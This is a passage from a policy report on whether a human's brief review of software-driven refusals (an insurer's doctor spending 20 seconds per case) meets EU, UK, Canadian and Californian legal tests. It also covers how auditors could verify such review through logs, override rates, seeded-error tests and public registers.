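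The Act doesn't settle what counts as meaningful human involvement. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do or do not qualify. Those regulations could rule out 20-second reviews or approve them. The ICO consulted on draft guidance in March 2026, but its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on November 13. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year.

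A separate rule in the same Act, for the intelligence services, is a clue to what "meaningful" means. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that rule, the doctor's override button would keep a decision from counting as entirely automated even if she never used it. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, so "meaningful" presumably requires more than an opportunity to intervene.

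The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights has taken a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), which called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

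Independence is hard to achieve. In the heart-sound experiment, even answering before seeing the AI's advice did not protect participants from its errors. A doctor who sees "87" first may struggle to form her own view, even with the whole file in front of her. The committee's recommendations are not law, and the government missed its deadline to respond and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

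### Laws that require a person

Under Article 22 and its British successor, human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules. Other laws make it an obligation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed. Developers must build them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026).

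The doctor's button meets the requirement that she can override the software. It is more doubtful that she can interpret a score of 87 with no explanation beside it. Even if a training manual explains the scale, as the developer might argue, she would know that 87 means "probably unnecessary" but not what to check.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It sorts automated systems into four levels by likely impact, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. Under a literal reading, the doctor's click might be enough, since nothing is final until she confirms it. But a Canadian court could reason as Judge Drozd did about Cigna's plans, and hold that someone who only pushes a button has not made a decision.

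California's privacy regulations give the most usable definition of real review. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the business must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations cover significant decisions by businesses in fields such as lending, housing, employment and health care, and businesses already using software to make such decisions must comply by January 1, 2027.

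California also has a health insurance law, SB 1120, which since January 2025 has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually, using independent medical judgment.

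These laws come closest to describing the reviewer's work. The doctor in the example has the right licence, but she broke California's rule by not opening the records. However, state insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if an insurer handles the paperwork.

### The doctor's 20 seconds

No single refusal would fall under all of these rules. Canada's directive covers only federal bodies, California's privacy law exempts much medical information, and an insurer's claims software may not be on the AI Act's high-risk list. The table applies each test to the same 20-second review, as if every rule covered it.

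| Test | Does the doctor's review pass? | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | No, because she did not consider the relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK Article 22A | Very probably not | The insurer must provide safeguards, and meet stricter conditions for health data |
| UK rule for the intelligence services | Yes, because she could have rejected the result | Restrictions on entirely automated decisions apply |
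| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Doubtful, because she may be unable to interpret the score | The developer has breached a design duty |
| Canada's directive | Yes if read literally | The department has breached government policy |
| California's privacy regulations | No, because she analysed no other information | The business owes notice and usually an opt-out |
| California's SB 1120 | No, because she did not consider the patient's history | The insurer has broken state insurance law |

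Under nearly every test, the reviewer must have the formal power to override the decision, but that power is enough only under the weakest tests. Changing one feature of the case shows where the other tests differ.

If the software gave a reason, such as "no physiotherapy tried", but the doctor still had only 20 seconds, the developer would be better placed under Article 14 because the doctor would have something to check. Her review would not satisfy SB 1120, since she would still not have considered the patient's history. If she instead had 20 minutes and read the whole file, but the score remained unexplained, her review would probably satisfy SB 1120 and the GDPR guidance. California's privacy regulations would still require the insurer to show that she knew how to use the score. Britain's caseworkers for benefit advances might fail a strict version of that requirement because they never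 see the model's score, even though not seeing it makes them more independent.

None of these tests sets a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be crude, because a duplicate claim takes seconds to check and a disputed operation may take an hour. But without one, the insurer can argue that an experienced doctor needs only 20 seconds, and someone has to prove otherwise.

### When nobody has to prove compliance

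The GDPR requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. The 2018 guidance adds that they should record in their data protection impact assessments how much humans are involved and at what stage. Organizations may never have to produce that evidence unless a regulator or court asks for it.

The knee patient is badly placed to challenge the review. Her letter says that a doctor reviewed the request, but she does not know that the review took 20 seconds. In Britain, her right to learn about an automated decision depends on whether it was solely automated, and the insurer judges that first. If the insurer believes the doctor's click counts as meaningful involvement, it will not send her the information that might help her challenge that belief.

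Employers seem to make this mistake already. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software. It found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, and a summary published by Chambers adds that they did not realize this. We can't tell from 30 employers how common the problem is across the economy. But a company that doesn't think it owes applicants safeguards is unlikely to tell the people it rejects about them. In May 2026, the ICO (2026) also cited evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" in a draft assessment of its new guidance.

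Britain's rules for the police make checking harder still. A force can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, they might obstruct an investigation, as long as it reconsiders the decision soon afterwards with meaningful human involvement. There are good reasons not to alert a suspect, but a person who does not know about the decision cannot question how well it was reconsidered, so the protection depends on the force's own account.

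Even when people complain, enforcement is slow. In the Uber case, 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organization to the French regulator, which had to pass the case to its Dutch counterpart. The fine came four years after the last of the incidents, and it is still under appeal. People who lose a single insurance claim rarely have such a large group to complain with.

The AI Act provides for regulators and fines, so McClune goes too far in writing that nobody explains how to carry out or enforce its oversight requirement. But a fine deters a company only if it expects someone to check its reviews. Suppose the insurer refuses 10,000 requests a month and a doctor's time costs $100 an hour. Replacing 20-minute reviews with 20-second ones would save about $3.9 million a year. If the chance of a penalty in any year is 2 percent, the penalty would have to be nearly $200 million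 to outweigh the saving. Raising the chance to 20 percent would bring that down to about $20 million.

Lawmakers could also treat every significant decision made with software as solely automated unless the organization proves that its reviewers meet the test. The Amsterdam appeal court in effect asked this of Uber, but only after drivers had sued. Under a general rule, organizations whose reviewers already do the job would have to spend time documenting it. The rule would also fail if regulators accepted weak proof, such as a log showing that a file was open for 20 minutes when the doctor was actually working on something else.

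## Records and audits that could verify the claim

A log showing that a file stayed open for 20 minutes is weak proof of review. Outsiders would be much harder to mislead if they also knew what the reviewer read, how often the reviewer disagreed with the software, and what happened on appeal. The most direct check is to plant wrong recommendations among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Public registers and audits rarely require any of this.

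### Records of the reviewers' work

The number of cases per reviewer hour limits how careful the review can be. A doctor who refuses 3,000 claims an hour cannot be reading the files. But a low number doesn't show that the review is careful, because a reviewer with three cases an hour may still sign whatever the software proposes. An organization can also lower the figure by counting hours spent in training or on the phone, or by including supervisors who never open a case. An auditor should therefore work from rosters and computer logs instead of the total number of staff.

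Verifying how reviewers divide their time requires a record of the time spent on each case, because an average can't show it. Two agencies could each review 10,000 refusals at an average of about 60 seconds per case, with one spending about a minute on every case and the other spending 3 seconds on each of 9,500 cases and 19 minutes on each of the remaining 500.

The UK regulator, the ICO, found a similar pattern in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who looks properly at candidates the software marks "green" but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. An auditor should therefore ask for review times by type of recommendation. Very short times can be legitimate, as with duplicate claims, and long ones are easy to fake. A manager could have the software block the "confirm" button for two minutes, which would increase recorded review times without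 making anyone read more.

Overrides in each direction need to be counted separately. Suppose software recommends 5,000 approvals and 5,000 refusals, and reviewers change 400 of them. If all 400 changes turned approvals into refusals, the reviewers helped nobody whom the software had wrongly refused, even though the overall override rate of 4 percent could suggest a working safeguard. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. It matters whether officers raised or lowered the risk rating in the other 5 percent, since a lower rating could deprive a victim of protection.

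A low override rate can also mean that the software is usually right, which could have been the case in the Polish job centres. An organization can raise its rate by counting trivial changes, such as a corrected date, as overrides. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends logging the reason for each override, which makes these trivial changes easier to spot.

A record of what the reviewer saw should list the documents opened and whether the reviewer saw the software's recommendation first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that reviewers need to have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. A list of opened documents is evidence only that they had the information, and an organization can fake the list by having the software open every document automatically.

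An auditor can partly verify a reviewer's authority to override decisions by reading the written rules and software permissions. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no real difference. For example, a claims reviewer has only a pseudo-option if they can confirm a refusal or send it back to the same software but cannot approve the claim.

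*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, participants saw six, four, two or one of the possible actions and could pick one or reject them all. Those who saw a single action felt less responsible for a crash than those who saw two or more. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. They were not professional overseers and nothing real was at stake, but the result suggests that a "reject" button alone does not give people a sense of authority.

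Staff may also have real authority and not use it. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. The participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An auditor should therefore compare how long it takes to override a decision and to confirm one, count how often managers reverse overrides, and interview reviewers without their managers present.

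Appeal outcomes show whether a later, usually closer, review reaches the same result. If appeals overturn many refusals because of facts that were already in the file, the first reviewers probably missed them. But the success rate of appeals can exaggerate how often refusals are wrong, as it may in the appeals against Cigna and UnitedHealth. An organization can also improve its figures by making appeals difficult or quietly paying the strongest claimants before their appeals are counted.

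An auditor can have skilled staff reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the first result. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate for decision logs. But sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, so it may come too late to help the people in the sample and does not directly help anyone else.

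### A seeded-error test

These records show whether reviewers had the chance to catch mistakes. A seeded-error test measures whether they do catch them.

Suppose an auditor plants 200 wrong recommendations in a benefits agency's normal queue and the reviewers catch 30, or 15 percent. Another 200 errors might have given a slightly different catch rate, so the auditor also calculates a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. About two standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 20 percent. With only 20 planted errors and 3 catches, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 3 to 38 percent.

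The calculation treats the 200 cases as independent. If ten reviewers each got 20 planted errors and some were much more careful than others, the interval would be wider.

If the agency's software wrongly refuses 500 people a month, reviewers with a 15 percent catch rate correct about 75 of those refusals and leave about 425 in place. The statement "An officer checks every refusal" could still be literally true, but it would badly mislead a claimant who relied on it.

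The catch rate can be misleading, because reviewers who overrode 15 percent of all recommendations at random would also catch about 15 percent of the errors. The auditor should therefore plant 200 correct recommendations too. If reviewers also override 30 of those, there is no evidence that they can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If they override only 2, the 30 errors they caught reflect real judgment, even though they missed most of the errors. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person has to distinguish signs of trouble from everything else.

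An auditor should never change a real applicant's recommendation, because a missed error could then cost that person a benefit. A safer test would work as follows:

1. The auditor takes closed cases for which independent experts agree on the right answer, such as refusals overturned on appeal, and changes the names and other identifying details.
2. The auditor pairs each case with a wrong or correct recommendation and adds it to the queue under a fictional identity.
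3. The computer system stops each test decision before it can trigger a letter or payment.
4. The agency pays for extra reviewer time so that real applicants don't wait longer. At 20 minutes each, 400 test cases take about 133 hours.
5. The auditor removes the test cases from the agency's statistics and from any data used to train the software.

Data protection authorities already recommend testing human reviewers. The EDPS checklist includes regularly introducing "red team" anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, but only where the test would not harm individuals or staff performance. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

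Reviewers must not know which cases are planted, or they will take more care over those and the test won't measure their usual work. Managers shouldn't know either, since they could assign the planted cases to their best staff. The agency can tell reviewers that it runs tests throughout the year, which is fairer to them and may keep them alert. An unusual reference number or a missing letter could reveal a planted case, so after the test the auditor can show reviewers a mixture of real and planted cases and ask them to guess which is which. If they do no better than chance, the planted cases were probably well hidden.

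The auditor should choose which errors to plant, because an agency that wanted a good score could plant only obvious ones. The auditor should report results separately for easy and hard errors. Planted errors should be rare. If half the queue were wrong, reviewers would soon become suspicious and look harder than usual.

### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with testing reviewers at work. A checklist might cover whether reviewers had training and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor can complete it quickly, but a company could pass even if its reviewers caught nothing. Testing reviewers at work gives better evidence but takes time and expertise. The results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after the software or staff change.

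Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. A regulator could similarly use review times and override rates to decide where to test. An agency whose reviewers spend a median of five seconds on each refusal would be an obvious candidate for a seeded-error test.

A test still needs a pass mark, and none exists. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organization could defend it afterwards as the best one possible. A regulator could prevent this by setting the pass mark before the test. That is harder where experts disagree about the right answer, as they often do about fairness, because an auditor cannot plant an error if experts don't agree that it is one.

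Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, catching 10 wrongful evictions matters more than catching 30 small overpayments, so a catch rate should account for how serious the errors are. They offer a template for documenting who oversees a system, what they monitor and when they intervene. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can be used to find design flaws before anyone is harmed, but not to check whether reviewers follow the design. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating oversight remains an open problem.

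### Public registers and impact assessments

The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023) is a template for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. Its fields cover how staff review a tool's output, what information the tool gives them, how many decisions it affects, what training staff receive and how people can appeal. The guidance recommends about 150 words for this part and estimates that a whole record takes three to five hours. These fields do not require reviewer hours, review times or override rates.

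The guidance includes a fictional council whose software allocates about 3,000 school places a year. The admissions team "sense checks" the results before the council announces them. Five people would have nearly four minutes for each child if they spent a week on this and about 24 seconds if they spent one afternoon, but the published record would be the same.

Coverage has improved quickly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the total at 125 by spring 2026. It also reports that the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover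 public bodies attached to departments or tools that departments had failed to identify. An unofficial count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has since reached 136 records from 73 bodies.

Each public body writes and approves its own record. The central ATRS team advises on the record and publishes it, but the guidance does not provide for anyone to check whether the description of human review matches practice. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the service examined in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Higher trust would not show that the records are accurate, because a false record could also increase it.

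The Dutch algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, has a field for human intervention that each organization fills in itself. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government, only about 5 percent of which were in the register. The law did not require registration at the time.

Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment for each automated decision system covered by the country's directive. The assessment is a questionnaire that departments fill out themselves. It covers whether staff can override the system and whether the department will log overrides, but not the number of overrides. By 2025, departments had published only a few dozen assessments. It is hard to judge compliance from that number without a reliable count of the systems that need an assessment.

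Canada also requires a peer review before launch for all but the lowest-impact systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows both government experts and outsiders to act as reviewers. At that stage, reviewers can criticize the plan for human review but cannot observe how staff will behave after launch.

Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Some make sweeping promises. The Department of Social Services, which oversees welfare policy, states that a human checks all AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The country's workplace regulator promises that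 staff "review and verify all outputs", according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman*. The tracker keeps dated versions of each statement, so outsiders can see when an agency changes its promise, but it cannot show whether staff do the checking.

Agencies can fail to meet even a weak duty to publish if nobody enforces it. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) report in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency did not meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI.

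### Outside audits, insurers' reports and enforcement

Unlike readers of a register, national audit offices can demand files and question staff. Britain's National Audit Office looked into the Universal Credit advances system and described its manual review. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. But such audits cover few systems, and an audit of rules and documents can miss what reviewers actually do. An audit office that already has access to an agency's files could add a seeded-error test.

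The ICO's recruitment inquiry looked past official descriptions and found employers relying on solely automated decisions without realizing it. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the ICO wrote to 16 organizations, which committed to improve. Verifying those improvements would require a follow-up check.

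US insurers have more specific reporting duties, but these reveal little about human review. Since 2026, federal rules have required private Medicare plans and some other insurers to publish yearly figures on prior authorization, their approval of care in advance. The figures include the shares of requests approved, refused and approved after appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. They don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a request, which could wait six days and then get ten seconds of a doctor's attention.

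Insurers do not have to include reviewer hours or override rates in the published figures. The figures also exclude refusals made after treatment, like those in Cigna's PxDx system. Patients cannot use the figures to check whether a doctor read their records, but CMS can audit Medicare plans, and California's SB 1120 lets state regulators inspect insurers' software.

Consumer-protection law can penalize a company for the false statement itself. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, acted against Presto Automation. Presto had claimed that its voice software removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders required human help.

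Both companies had exaggerated what their software could do. A company that exaggerates its human review makes the opposite false claim, but the same principle against deception could apply. The case would be strongest if the company had made a specific promise, such as "a doctor reads your records before we refuse care", and its logs showed that doctors rarely opened them. A vague statement such as "People remain at the center of our approach" would be much harder to disprove.

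Neither agency routinely collects evidence about human review, so a case would probably depend on a complaint, a leak or an investigation. The FTC generally cannot act against government agencies, and US states do most insurance regulation. The FTC therefore has limited or no authority over many of the promises that matter most to benefit claimants and patients.

### Privacy, staff time and override quotas

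Detailed logs can harm the people they are meant to protect. A record of the documents a doctor opened may reveal a patient's illness, and a record of every click puts the doctor under constant surveillance. An organization can publish totals and give the underlying records only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. It should leave out figures for very small groups, because someone might recognize a claimant from them.

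Checking also takes staff time. Deciding 10 percent of 10,000 monthly refusals again, at 20 minutes each, would take 333 hours a month, or two or three full-time reviewers. A yearly seeded-error test with 400 cases would take far less time, even including preparation. A small charity that uses software to sort a few hundred grant applications might reasonably do neither and have a person decide every case.

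Reviewers may resent planted cases, especially if managers use the results to punish individuals. Reviewers who resent them may hide doubts or spend their time trying to spot the tests. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for the underlying causes of failures instead of scapegoats. If a whole team catches only 15 percent of errors, its workload or screen design is a more likely explanation than carelessness by every reviewer.

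Targets for override rates can do even more damage. The EDPS checklist suggests using override frequency as a performance measure. Suppose a regulator treats any rate below 5 percent as suspicious, and an agency's software is wrong in 1 percent of 10,000 cases. Perfect reviewers would override only the 100 wrong recommendations. To reach 5 percent, they would also have to override 400 correct ones, and some people would lose benefits they were entitled to.

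Productivity targets, by contrast, reward staff who accept the software's output quickly, as Gaube and colleagues note. A regulator should therefore set no quota for overrides and judge reviewers on both how many planted errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they leave alone. Reviewers may still learn to recognize the planted errors, so the auditor has to keep changing them and include new kinds of mistakes found through appeals.
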